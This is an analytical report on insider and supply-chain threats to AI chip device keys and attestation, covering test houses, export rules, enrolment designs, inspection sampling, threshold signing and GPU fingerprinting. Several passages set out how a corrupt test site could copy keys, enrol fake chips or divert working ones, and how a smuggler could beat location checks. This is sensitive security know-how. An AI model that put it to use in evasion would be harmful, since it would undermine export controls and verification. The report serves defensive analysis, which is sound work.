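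The Justice Department is investigating whether Alice Huang broke foreign agent laws, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say*. That investigation is separate from an existing federal one into possible export violations, and the suspicion about her remains an allegation.

Neither Huang's written testimony nor Nvidia's announcement mentions device keys, and the public allegations concern exports and possible espionage in general. The risk to keys would come from a chief executive's authority over the people who handle them, since he would not normally handle them himself. Huang told the senators that Nvidia's chief security officer will now report directly to him. That should give security more weight inside the company, but it would do little to protect against a compromised chief executive. The board's new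 committee on national security and export control, which consists only of independent directors, might offer better protection if security staff can take concerns to it without going through him.

### How likely is it?

There is no publicly documented case of an insider stealing an AI chip's device key or a vendor's issuing key. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a well-executed theft would leave few signs. If each theft had an independent 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that ten thefts would all stay secret is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

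The known cases are also a skewed sample. TSMC's engineers repeatedly opened files they had no good reason to open, on a network that recorded it. Crypto AG's owners and GCHQ were more careful, and their operations became public mainly through leaks. Relying only on prosecutions therefore makes insiders look clumsier and more commercially motivated than they are. News coverage, on the other hand, overstates how often insiders misuse their access, because nobody reports on the many thousands of employees who have access to secrets and never misuse it.

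A vendor can still reason about how the risk grows with the number of people. Suppose that *n* people could each compromise the keys alone, and that each has an independent chance *q* of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one does so within *t* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿᵗ.

If *q* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one compromise over ten years is 39% with 50 such people and about 5% with five. Nobody knows the value of *q*, and it would presumably rise if stolen keys became more valuable to smugglers. The formula assumes that each person is compromised independently. If an executive, an owner or a government directs the whole group, cutting the group from 50 to five may only make the secret easier to keep.

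## What could a foreign packaging, test or assembly site do?

Many of the people who handle an AI chip before it reaches its buyer work in other countries and are hired by companies other than the vendor. Local law may oblige them to help an intelligence agency. The harm they could do depends mainly on what their site does to the chip, and less on who owns the site or where it is.

### Where companies finish the leading chips

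No vendor publishes a full list of its packaging and test sites, so the table draws on company announcements and trade reports, mostly from 2025. It leaves out many smaller suppliers, but it should still be broadly right in late 2026 because new plants take years to build.

| Vendor | Packaging | Final test | Server assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | TSMC and SPIL, in Taiwan | Mainly KYEC, in Taiwan | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others, mostly in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States |
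| AMD (Instinct accelerators) | Mainly TSMC, in Taiwan | Not clearly documented | Supermicro, Dell and others, in several countries |
| Google (TPUs) | Mainly TSMC, in Taiwan | Not clearly documented | Celestica, Quanta and others, in Asia and North America |
| Huawei (Ascend) | Contractors in mainland China | Mainland China | Huawei and its partners, in China |

Some of this work is moving to the United States. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that it was working with Amkor and SPIL on packaging and testing in Arizona, and with Foxconn and Wistron on server plants in Texas. TSMC began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona that October, but the wafers still had to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging. Amkor expected its own Arizona plant to start production in early 2028.

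None of these vendors has said which site provisions its device keys. If Nvidia provisions them at final test, as in the open designs, the most sensitive site for its GPUs may be a test house in Taiwan.

### AMD's joint ventures with Tongfu

In 2016 AMD sold an 85% stake in its packaging and test plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to the Chinese company now called Tongfu Microelectronics. The plants mainly handle AMD's processors for PCs, servers and game consoles, along with graphics chips.

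It is less clear whether they handle AI accelerators. AMD's annual reports don't break down the ventures' work by product. Chinese press reports in 2023 linked Tongfu to packaging and test work on AMD's MI300 accelerator but didn't specify which steps or which plant.

Export rules make routine work on the most powerful accelerators unlikely. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. That requirement presumably covers both ventures, including the one in Malaysia. AMD may have obtained a licence, but there is no public record of one.

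The ventures could matter to attestation even if they never handle an accelerator, because AMD's EPYC server processors also have device keys, which they use to sign attestations about protected virtual machines. AMD has not disclosed whether those keys are installed at Suzhou, Penang or somewhere else. Tongfu's ownership is a good reason to ask what staff at the plants can access, but it is not evidence that anyone there has misused that access.

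### What each kind of site could do

The table assumes that the vendor provisions keys at final test.

| What the site does | Could it copy secrets? | Could it enrol a false chip? | Could it keep extra chips? | Could it alter the hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only mounts chips in packages | No, because the chips hold no secrets yet | No | Yes, by reporting good chips as broken | It could add or swap a part inside the package |
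| Runs the first powered test | Yes, if secrets arrive unencrypted or a test path exposes them | Yes, if it can pass off a laptop's public key as a chip's | Yes, by reporting good chips as failures | It could also leave debug access open or load altered firmware |
| Runs the test and certifies keys | The same | Yes, without needing a chip at all | Yes, and it could give them valid certificates | The same |
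| Assembles servers | Not normally | Not normally | It could divert finished GPUs that already have valid identities | It could add or swap parts on a board |

If the vendor provisions keys at wafer test instead, a packaging site receives chips that already contain them. Flashbots warns that someone might extract a key from a chip before its protections are in place, and a bare chip is easier to get at than one sealed in a package. But the attacker would have to work on one chip at a time and would probably damage many of them.

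A test site that copies secrets electronically can do so for every chip it handles. The copying leaves almost no evidence, because the chips, certificates and production counts are all correct.

False enrolments are easier to catch, provided that someone compares counts from different companies. Suppose a foundry sends 10,000 chips to a test house, which finds that 9,600 work. Having more certificates than working chips would expose a thief at the test house, so a careful one would record 50 failed chips as good and enrol 50 keys made on a laptop in their place. The test house's records would be consistent, but the board maker would receive 50 fewer working chips than the records show. The vendor would notice only if it checked the board maker's count and nobody at the board maker was helping the thief.

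The test house could also report 50 good chips as failures. If the chips can run without a certificate, they are valuable to a smuggler, who gets computing power that no regulator knows exists. A location check can't find a chip that was never registered. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for verified destruction, which would expose the missing 50. Chips that disappear before packaging are less useful, because the thief would have to find memory for them. Each of Nvidia's B200 GPUs has eight memory stacks, so 50 GPUs would need 400.

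Altered hardware could do the most damage to users, for example by leaking data or weakening the random number generator. A packaging house can't easily redraw a chip's circuits, so the foundry is the more obvious place to do this. Inspectors can look for changes with infrared light, which passes through silicon. Flashbots describes infrared imaging as promising but too coarse to show wiring. A hidden circuit that waits for one particular 64-bit value needs more than 400 transistors, which may be enough to show up. But a slight change to the chemical treatment of the silicon could weaken a physically unclonable function (PUF) and remain invisible.

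There is no public case of a packaging, test or assembly site attacking an AI chip's keys in any of these ways. The best-known allegation about server hardware comes from a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek article, which claimed that Chinese operatives had added spy chips to Supermicro boards at subcontractors' factories. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. Even if the claim is true, it concerns implants rather than device keys.

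### What approved packaging companies declare

The United States vets packaging and test companies, but for a different purpose. BIS's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, targets customers who lie to foundries. A Chinese company might use a shell company to order a chip just below the export limits, then pay a packaging house to build it into something more powerful.

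Under the rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer is on a list of approved companies, or meets the conditions for a temporary status called "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and declares that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
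- An approved packaging and test company packages the chip and makes the same declaration.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS calls the declaration an attestation, but no chip signs anything. The company doesn't count transistors either. It multiplies the density of the manufacturing process by the area of the silicon:

*T* = *density* × *area*.

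If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre chip counts as 25 billion transistors and passes, but a package containing two of them counts as 50 billion and fails.

BIS approved 24 companies. Nine are Taiwanese, including TSMC and ASE, which owns SPIL, six are South Korean and five are American. BIS excluded companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China because they might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. A similar worry applies to keys, but the published criteria for approval don't mention keys. BIS looked at each company's ownership, trade in chips and record on export controls, among other things.

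The transistor count is unrelated to key security. A test house could copy the device key of every chip it handled and still declare the count truthfully, because the count depends only on manufacturing process and area.

The declaration isn't meant for the leading AI chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a packager couldn't truthfully declare it to be under the limit. Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon are approved designers, and can overcome the presumption without using an approved packager. KYEC, which tests many of Nvidia's GPUs, is not on the list of approved packagers. Neither is Tongfu, but the list doesn't stop AMD from using it for ordinary processors.

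The system is still in force, though BIS has changed it twice in 2026. In April, BIS moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). The November rule then closed some of the routes. According to 이's report in a South Korean technology newspaper, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026), a declaration by a foundry or approved packager no longer helps if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the countries of concern, such as China or Russia. The same now applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers can use only the first route.

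Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 19 November as the date the changes took effect. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still revise them. The new restrictions depend on where the chip's designer is, and BIS has not added any requirements for how a test site handles keys.

### Enrolling a chip at an untrusted site

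Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tried to design an enrolment process that would be safe even if the test site were dishonest. They worry that such a site could spy on a new chip's identifier and use it to register a counterfeit. Their paper, *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, proposes CITADEL, a security block that a company could build into a larger chip.

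CITADEL computes the identifier from PUF cells scattered among several parts of the chip. Enrolment happens when the chip first receives power:

1. Staff place the chip inside an HSM, which controls the chip throughout enrolment and connects it to an online registry.
2. CITADEL collects the PUF patterns from the different parts of the chip, one part at a time. It keeps the other parts switched off so that they can't listen in.
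3. CITADEL combines the patterns into a chip identifier and encrypts it with a communication key from the HSM. The chip sends the result to the registry.
4. The registry checks whether it already has that identifier. If it does, it refuses the request. If not, it records the chip and accepts no further registrations under that identifier.
5. The chip and the registry exchange other secrets, including the keys that unlock parts of the chip's design. The HSM then moves the chip into its next lifecycle state.

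At later sites, the chip can prove that it is registered but can't register again. A site needs a separate 256-bit key to move the chip to the next state. Chips that a factory made without permission would not be registered, and would presumably lack the unlocking keys too.

The duplicate check helps against copying. If a counterfeiter registered a stolen identifier first, the registry would refuse the genuine chip, and someone would have to find out why. But if a site could get a fake device through the HSM with a random pattern as its identifier, one the registry had never seen, the duplicate check alone would not stop it.

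So almost everything depends on the HSM. Raj and colleagues compare it to a cash machine, explicitly assuming that an attacker may be able to destroy it but can't corrupt what it does or sends. They cite other research to support this. The assumption is more plausible for one sealed machine than for a whole factory, but it requires trusting whoever builds, loads and maintains the HSM. An insider at that company could undermine enrolment at every site that used its machines.

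CITADEL also keeps a registry of chip identifiers, unlocking keys and cryptographic keys, so a thief who broke into it might get secrets for many chips at once, as the hackers who breached SK Telecom did. A version for AI chips could avoid some of this risk by registering only public keys.

Raj and colleagues built the design and found that it adds little to a chip's area or power use. The low overhead is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how enrolment would go in a busy test house that could gain from cheating. They designed this version to protect against counterfeiting, overproduction and reverse engineering, and a chip would need an additional defence against malicious circuits.

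### Rival governments in the same factory

If the United States and China relied on chips to verify an agreement about AI, neither would likely accept keys that the other had provisioned alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body could jointly supervise the production of "guarantee processors", security chips attached to AI chips that would produce verifiable claims about how those AI chips had been used. Most of their measures could also apply to a GPU's own security processor.

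Factory staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would keep at least one representative on site. Machines could be locked so that producing a different chip design requires the international body's authorisation. Sites would ship parts to one another in tamper-evident packaging.

The organisers would also send chips from each production line to randomly chosen test facilities owned by someone other than the manufacturer. Suppose there are four equally busy test sites, one of them corrupt, and the attacker has altered ten chips in a way that testers at an honest site would detect. The chance that all ten go to the corrupt site is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million.

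Random routing protects much less against copied keys. The corrupt site would still receive a quarter of all production and could copy every secret it was able to read. If a smuggler bought 100 chips at random, about 25 would have passed through that site. The smuggler couldn't choose which 25, but might not need to.

Finally, inspectors would take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and test them extensively. They would check that the devices disable themselves when someone tampers with them, and examine at least some under a microscope to compare the circuits with the approved design. Customers would also receive randomly assigned devices, so an attacker couldn't arrange to buy a compromised batch.

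Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the whole procedure and paying outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat it. They argue that secrecy would achieve little because the main suspects are the participating governments, which would know the procedure anyway. They conclude that even an imperfect version would probably leave production harder to attack than chips already in use.

That seems reasonable for altered hardware, since an attacker would have to get past several separate checks. It is less convincing for keys, because a representative on the factory floor who would notice someone opening a crate can't see a test machine save an extra copy of a key. The two blocs would have to inspect the test machines' software and network connections too.

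Aarne and Petrie also describe a way for the blocs to avoid trusting each other's factories. Each bloc would make its own security processor, and every device would contain both and lock itself if their outputs didn't match. For attestation, each bloc could provision one key, and a verifier could require signatures from both. An insider who copied one bloc's keys then couldn't impersonate a device alone. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, the extra processor would raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The two processors would also need an enclosure that both blocs trusted.

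Nobody has tried joint oversight of this kind in an AI chip factory. It would need cooperation from the foundries and a political agreement that doesn't exist. Flashbots expects that foundries with secret designs and processes will resist letting outsiders make detailed images of their chips.

### How many chips would inspectors have to destroy?

To examine a chip's circuits fully, inspectors have to strip it layer by layer, which destroys it. The chips in use have therefore never been inspected this way, so buyers rely on the results from a sample.

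Let *f* be the share of chips that someone has altered and *s* the number that inspectors choose at random. Each chosen chip has a chance of 1 − *f* of being unaltered, so the chance that all *s* are unaltered is (1 − *f*)ˢ. If inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine, the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ.

Suppose a factory makes one million chips.

| Share altered | Altered chips in one million | Chance of detection with 300 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
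|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |

At $30,000 a chip, destroying 300 samples would cost $9 million, which is affordable for a production run worth $30 billion. Destroying 30,000 would cost $900 million. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a factory that alters many of its chips, but not one that alters a few for a particular target.

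Aarne and Petrie get a similar result. They calculate that inspectors who sample one chip in 1,000 have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. (Their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance that inspectors sample none of them, which is actually 37%.) If only 100 devices are compromised, the chance is under 10%. They note that stealing a powerful AI model might take only one compromised device, which inspectors would have a one in 1,000 chance of sampling.

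The choice of samples has to be unpredictable. If an insider learns which chips the inspectors will take, the factory can leave those alone and alter the rest. Another difficulty, Flashbots points out, is that inspectors destroy the evidence as they examine it. They may have images of an altered circuit but no way to prove which chip it came from, so an accused manufacturer could say they faked the images.

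Inspectors may also miss an alteration that is right in front of them. If they recognise an altered chip with probability *d*, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ˢ.

If 1% of chips are altered and inspectors sample 300, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78% when *d* is one half. If a test site has copied the chips' keys without altering anything, *d* is zero and so is the chance of detection, even if the inspectors destroy all one million chips.

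## Which safeguards limit what one insider or one site can do?

Inspecting finished chips can't reveal that someone copied their keys, so a vendor has to make copying and false certification difficult from the start. A well-defended provisioning process would combine six measures:

| Measure | What it blocks | What a verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip generation | Copying secrets from a file, test machine or key database | The design of the random number generator, and that testers can't read its output |
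| Authenticated export of the public key | Passing off a laptop's key as a chip's | Whoever knows the chips' authentication key or controls the provisioning station |
| Limited authority for each site | Using one site's issuing key to certify another site's products | The site, for its own products |
| Signing quotas | Unlimited false certificates | The figures behind the quota |
| Reconciliation with production records | Hiding false chips among real ones | That the companies supplying the records aren't colluding |
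| Independent log of certificates | Secret or backdated certificates | That someone compares the log with real chips |

No AI chip vendor has publicly described a process with all six safeguards. Google has described one with the first two, but for a different kind of chip.

### A sealed room at the test house

Titan is a small security chip that Google puts in its servers and network equipment. A contractor packages and tests it. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes a secure room at the contractor's site where the chips get their identities. The room has four cameras, and nobody is inside during provisioning. The door is meant to open only in an emergency. The process works like this:

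1. Chips enter through an enclosure in the wall, and an automated handler connects each one to a "Scribe". This is another Titan chip, covered in epoxy with tamper-evident markings.
2. The Scribe sends the new chip a provisioning program. The chip checks the program's signature before running it.
3. The chip generates its own device secret and burns it into its fuses. The Scribe never learns the secret.
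4. The chip computes its public key and sends it out in a message that it authenticates with a "class key". This key is part of the circuit design, so every chip of that type has the same one.
5. The Scribe signs the message with its own key, and Google adds the result to a registry.
6. When a machine containing the chip joins Google's network, Google's systems look for the chip's public key in the registry.

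To register a laptop's public key, a technician would need both the class key and a Scribe's signature. The first version of Caliptra, the open security block, had no comparable check of its own. CHIPS Alliance (2025) warns in the version 2.0 specification that with version 1.0 alone, someone between the chip and the certificate authority (CA) could submit a different key.

The class key and the Scribe protect against different people. Someone with the full circuit design could presumably find the class key but would have no access to the room. The test house has access to the room but doesn't have the design. A foundry that colluded with the test house might have both, but OpenTitan assumes this kind of collusion won't happen.

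Stealing a Scribe wouldn't help an attacker much, because it keeps its signing key in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Each time it starts, the Scribe has to fetch a copy of the key from Google, encrypted so that no other Scribe can decrypt it. Google could presumably refuse to send that copy to a missing Scribe.

Google Cloud has also said that the keys protecting the registry are offline and controlled by a quorum, a minimum number of people who must act together. This makes it harder for one database administrator to add a false chip to the registry. Google itself runs the registry, the Scribes' key service and the network that relies on them. That suits a company checking its own servers, but a regulator relying on a similar system at Nvidia would still have to trust Nvidia.

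### Limiting what a site can certify

A vendor can keep the issuing key away from the test site. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), a team at Intel, describe a service in which the test site reads each chip's public key at wafer test, adds the chip's identifier and signs the list. A separate facility checks the list and gets the certificates signed. The test site later writes the certificates into the chips.

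A thief at the test site could not steal an issuing key, because none is kept there, but could still add false entries to the list. The service also lets customers choose keys that are generated outside the chip and then injected into it. Chowdhury and colleagues call this option cost-effective, but customers who choose it would lose the protection of on-chip generation.

Separating the sites can slow production. Richardson notes that production managers worry about an assembly line waiting for a CA to respond. Intel's service probably avoids most of the waiting, because certificates can arrive while chips are between test stages.

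If a site needs its own issuing key, the vendor can restrict what the key can do. A CA's certificate can state how many further levels of authority may exist below it. Android's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, a design document for phone attestation, gives the example of a root with a limit of one and an intermediate authority with a limit of zero. The intermediate authority can certify devices, but verifiers will reject any new authority it creates. The vendor can also limit each key to a single product and a short period of use.

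None of this limits how many false certificates a corrupt site can issue for its own product. The vendor could cap that number by setting the hardware security module (HSM) to stop signing at a quota. In the earlier example of a test house that receives 10,000 chips and finds 9,600 working, a quota of 10,000 would leave enough signatures for 400 invented chips. The vendor can reduce this excess by cutting the quota as test results come in, but the test house supplies those results. If the number of working chips normally varies by 100 from one lot to the next, 50 false passes won't look unusual.

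The vendor therefore has to reconcile the test house's figures with other companies' records. For each lot,

*certificates* = *chips received* − *chips rejected*.

The foundry can confirm how many chips it sent, a separate disposal firm can count the rejects, and the board maker can count the working chips that arrive. Matching individual chips is better than matching totals. If every record includes the wafer number and the chip's position on the wafer, an insider can't hide an invented chip by losing a real one.

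Yunakovsky, Kot and colleagues (2021), in *Towards security recommendations for public-key infrastructures for production environments*, analyse a factory certificate system based on one at the German manufacturer Bosch. They assume that the production area is either trustworthy or able to alert others when certificates aren't issued as planned. The alerts shouldn't travel over the production line's own network, since an intruder there could block them. The researchers also assume that the main certificate authority is honest, and accept that if it isn't, perhaps no other safeguard would help.

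An independent log would make a dishonest CA easier to catch. It could work like Certificate Transparency, with verifiers rejecting any chip certificate that an outside organisation hasn't recorded. A thief with an issuing key would then have to log each forgery, and reconciling the log could expose it.

Vendors might object that a public log would reveal how many chips they make each week. They could hide the number with dummy entries, but those would make reconciliation harder. A confidential log run by a regulator might be a better compromise. Bellemare lists a blockchain record of verified chips as a research direction. No AI chip vendor is publicly known to keep an independent log of its device certificates.

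### Requiring two people

Two-person control means nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. For example, an HSM might sign a new site's certificate only after two employees insert their smartcards. The HSM itself should enforce the rule. DigiNotar required two people to approve a certificate, but it enforced this in ordinary software, which the intruder bypassed.

Suppose ten employees can approve requests, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. If one approval is enough, the system is at risk when at least one of them is corrupt:

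*P*(at least one) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If the system requires two approvals, at least two must be corrupt:

*P*(at least two) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.43%.

A second approval therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 22. The vendor can reduce it further by dividing the ten employees into two departments of five and requiring one approval from each. An attack then needs a corrupt employee in both departments, which has a probability of (1 − 0.99⁵)², or about 0.24%.

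These figures depend heavily on the employees being independent. Corrupt employees can recruit their friends, as the TSMC case showed, and a state can coerce everyone at a site at once. Let *c* be the chance that a state does so, and let *P*ₖ be the chance that at least *k* employees are corrupt for unrelated reasons. The total risk is

*R* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *P*ₖ.

If *c* is 1%, requiring two approvals gives a risk of about 1.4%. Requiring three reduces *P*ₖ to about 0.01%, but the total risk is still about 1.0%. Even requiring all ten would not bring it below 1%, because the state would control all ten.

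It helps more to put the approvers under different governments. If two sites must both approve, and each has an independent 1% chance of being coerced by a state, the chance that both are coerced is 0.01%. But two offices of the same company may not be independent if its home government can give orders to both.

Extra approvals also cause delay. Richardson warns that inconvenient access to signing keys can tempt technical staff to build workarounds. The usual compromise is to keep the root key offline, where using it can take days or even months, and a lower authority online for daily work. But a provisioning line needs signatures all day, so its issuing key will usually be online. Two people could approve each lot's quota, since approving every chip would be impractical.

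### Splitting a key

An organisation can also divide a secret key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it. The standard method, by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, hides the secret in the equation of a line or curve. Take a secret of 7 and *k* = 2, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Choose a random slope, say 3, to get

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* mod 11.

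Alice gets *f*(1) = 10, Bob gets *f*(2) = 2 and Carol gets *f*(3) = 5. Any two of them can work out the line and calculate *f*(0) = 7. One share alone reveals nothing, because for every possible secret there is a line through that point.

Richardson cites Shamir's suggestion of setting *n* = 2*k* − 1, so that a simple majority can recover the key. With five people, any three could recover it. Richardson advises organisations to keep both numbers confidential, because *k* is the number of people that someone would have to coerce. An organisation can safely publish the difference between *n* and *k*, which is the number of people it can lose and still recover the key.

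Secret sharing protects a backup well, but the holders have to reassemble the key before using it. Whoever controls the machine where they do this can copy the whole key. Threshold signing avoids this problem because each holder's device computes part of the signature, and the complete key never exists anywhere.

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, built a prototype called Myst that does this with chips from several makers. Their circuit board has 120 smartcard chips in 40 groups of three, and each group contains chips from three different manufacturers. A group creates and uses a key as follows:

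1. Each chip *i* picks a random secret *x*ᵢ and computes a public share *Y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Nobody can feasibly compute *x*ᵢ from *Y*ᵢ.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its public share. Once all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal the shares and check them against the hashes.
3. The group's public key is *Y* = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + *Y*₃. The matching secret key is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, but no chip ever computes it.
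4. To sign a message *m*, each chip supplies *R*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ*G*, where *r*ᵢ is a fresh secret number. An ordinary computer called the host adds these up to get *R*.
5. Each chip computes *e* = H(*R*‖H(*m*)‖*j*), where *j* is a counter that it never reuses, and returns *s*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ*e*.
6. The host adds the three results to get *s*. The signature is valid if *sG* + *eY* gives back an *R* with the right hash.

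The hashes in step 2 stop a malicious chip from choosing its public share after seeing the other two. Otherwise, it could choose a share that made the total a public key whose secret it already knew.

The key stays secret if at least one of the three chips is uncompromised. If each chip has an independent chance *q* of being compromised, the group is secure with probability 1 − *q*³, which is 99.9% when *q* is 10%. Mavroudis and colleagues point out that the chips need separate designers as well as separate factories. With a single designer, Myst protects only against tampering during fabrication. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) notes that customers can buy OpenTitan chips from a commercial partner or manufacture their own, and could use several suppliers. That would make it easier to use different factories, but all the chips would share one design.

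Myst is probably fast enough for a chip vendor's issuing system. A signature takes about half a second, no longer than with a single chip, and the whole board produces 77 a second, enough to sign a million chip certificates in about 3.6 hours. The main practical drawback is that any one of the three chips can block a signature by not taking part.

Myst alone wouldn't stop an authorised employee from requesting a false certificate, because uncompromised chips will sign whatever an authorised host sends. But each chip checks requests against its own list of authorised hosts, so a vendor could give one chip to the factory, one to its headquarters and one to an outside body, and all three would have to approve each certificate. Myst is a research prototype, not a product in use at a chip factory.

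### Certifying Android phones after sale

Google has deployed remote provisioning on a very large scale. Each phone generates a permanent key pair, the factory uploads the public key, and the phone later goes online to get short-lived certificates. Google introduced the system as an option in Android 12 and planned to make it mandatory in Android 13. According to Android's *Remote Key Provisioning*, Android 14 put the software in a module that can be updated separately.

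Bires says the main benefit at the factory is that phone makers no longer have to manage secret attestation keys, so their employees have no file of keys to leak. An employee could still upload a laptop's public key.

Phone makers can avoid uploading every key by certifying the keys themselves, but they then have to pass an audit of the factory's physical security, the CA and HSM configuration, and incident response procedures. Android recommends uploading instead, and warns that certification has "many disadvantages and costs". This seems a sensible incentive, because a company that wants the power to issue identities has to show that it can protect that power.

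In the last phase of Android's plan, the maker of the phone's main chip extracts or certifies the public key at its own facility before the phone maker does. If Google compared the two records, a corrupt employee at one company couldn't add a false phone without help from the other. A GPU vendor could likewise compare records from the test house and the server maker.

### A second secret added after delivery

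Caliptra lets a chip's owner add randomness after the chip leaves the factory. The fuses have 32 bytes of space for this "field entropy". Let *S*₀ be the device secret from the factory and *E* the field entropy. The chip computes a second secret,

*S*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *F*(*S*₀, *E*),

and derives a new identity key from it. An insider who copied *S*₀ at the factory can compute the original identity key but not the new one.

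The owner still has to confirm that the new key belongs to a genuine chip, because a laptop can also generate a random key. Normally the chip would sign the new public key with its factory identity key. But, as with replacing a leaked secret, a thief who has copied *S*₀ could sign a different key with an equally valid signature.

CHIPS Alliance therefore warns that the factory identity can't be the only evidence. The owner needs a registration process that a remote thief can't interfere with. One option would be to connect the chip by cable directly to a trusted computer in a closed room. The factory signature would be evidence that the key came from a genuine product, and the direct connection would show that it came from the chip in the room. After registering the new key, the owner should reject any other key signed with the factory identity unless the chip repeats the registration process.

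This protection fails if someone reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example when a chip goes back for repair. There is no general service for revoking the new certificates, so owners may have to keep their own list of accepted ones. Because the fuses are permanent, the first owner may leave no free space for a second-hand buyer.

Field entropy suits a cloud company that wants to protect itself from supply-chain attacks. It is less useful to a regulator tracking smuggled chips, because the owner may be the smuggler and could register a laptop instead of the chip. An inspector could supervise registration, or a trusted laboratory could do it before export. The laboratory's staff would be insiders too, but a thief at the chip factory could no longer defeat attestation alone.

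Caliptra takes up little chip area. CHIPS Alliance puts its size at about a quarter of a square millimetre, which would be about 0.03% of an H100. CHIPS Alliance also reports that Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists Caliptra among the components of Google's data-centre security. Nvidia contributed to the specification, but that isn't evidence that its GPUs contain Caliptra. It is unclear how many owners program the field entropy.

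### Recognising a GPU without a key

A different approach is to identify a GPU by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested this on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented from a cloud provider.

The program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect which unit reaches it first. The program repeats the race many times and records the counter values, which form a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines the delays and which threads take part, so the same GPU gives a different fingerprint for each seed. The verifier uses each seed only once so that a cheat can't replay an old fingerprint.

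Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run matched correctly 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they took the better match of two runs, accuracy was 100% (98.5% to 100%).

The results are promising, but 24 chips is a small sample. Tee and Happel note that they still need to test whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and changes in temperature. They also haven't ruled out that an attacker could simulate a GPU. Bellemare notes that researchers have used machine learning to attack physically unclonable functions that answer many different challenges, and a seeded fingerprint works in a similar way.

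Timing is another difficulty, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas a location check depends on milliseconds. A smuggler who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds. A signal can make a 5,800-kilometre round trip through fibre in that time, so the smuggler could move the GPU up to 2,900 kilometres further away without the reply arriving late.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a related method that probes the GPU's memory system. It works on consumer cards and combines identification with a location check that doesn't rely on the vendor's keys.

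Fingerprints could help if someone copied the device keys at the factory, because a laptop with a copied key couldn't reproduce the GPU's fingerprint. But someone has to record the fingerprints first. Tee and Happel propose doing this before the chips are sold but don't specify who would do it. If the vendor or test house did it, a corrupt employee could register one GPU's fingerprints under another GPU's serial number. A smuggler could then leave the first GPU in an approved data centre to pass checks meant for the second.

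The verifier's records would also be valuable to a thief. They have to include the seeds and the expected fingerprints, and anyone with a copy could answer future challenges without the GPU. The method is intended to avoid relying on device keys, but it would create something very like the key databases used for SIM cards.

A regulator could reduce the risk by recording its own fingerprints with its own secret seeds, perhaps at a warehouse before export. With eight runs per seed, as in the study, preparing for five years of weekly checks would take about 1.7 hours per GPU, and preparing for daily checks would take nearly 12 hours. The regulator could also require a valid signature from the device key, so that a thief would have to defeat both systems.

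### What site audits can establish

Other industries already audit the sites that handle their keys. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, accredits SIM card factories. The payment-card industry has similar standards for the factories that make and personalise bank cards. Security evaluations under Common Criteria, an international system, can include inspections of the sites where products are developed and manufactured.

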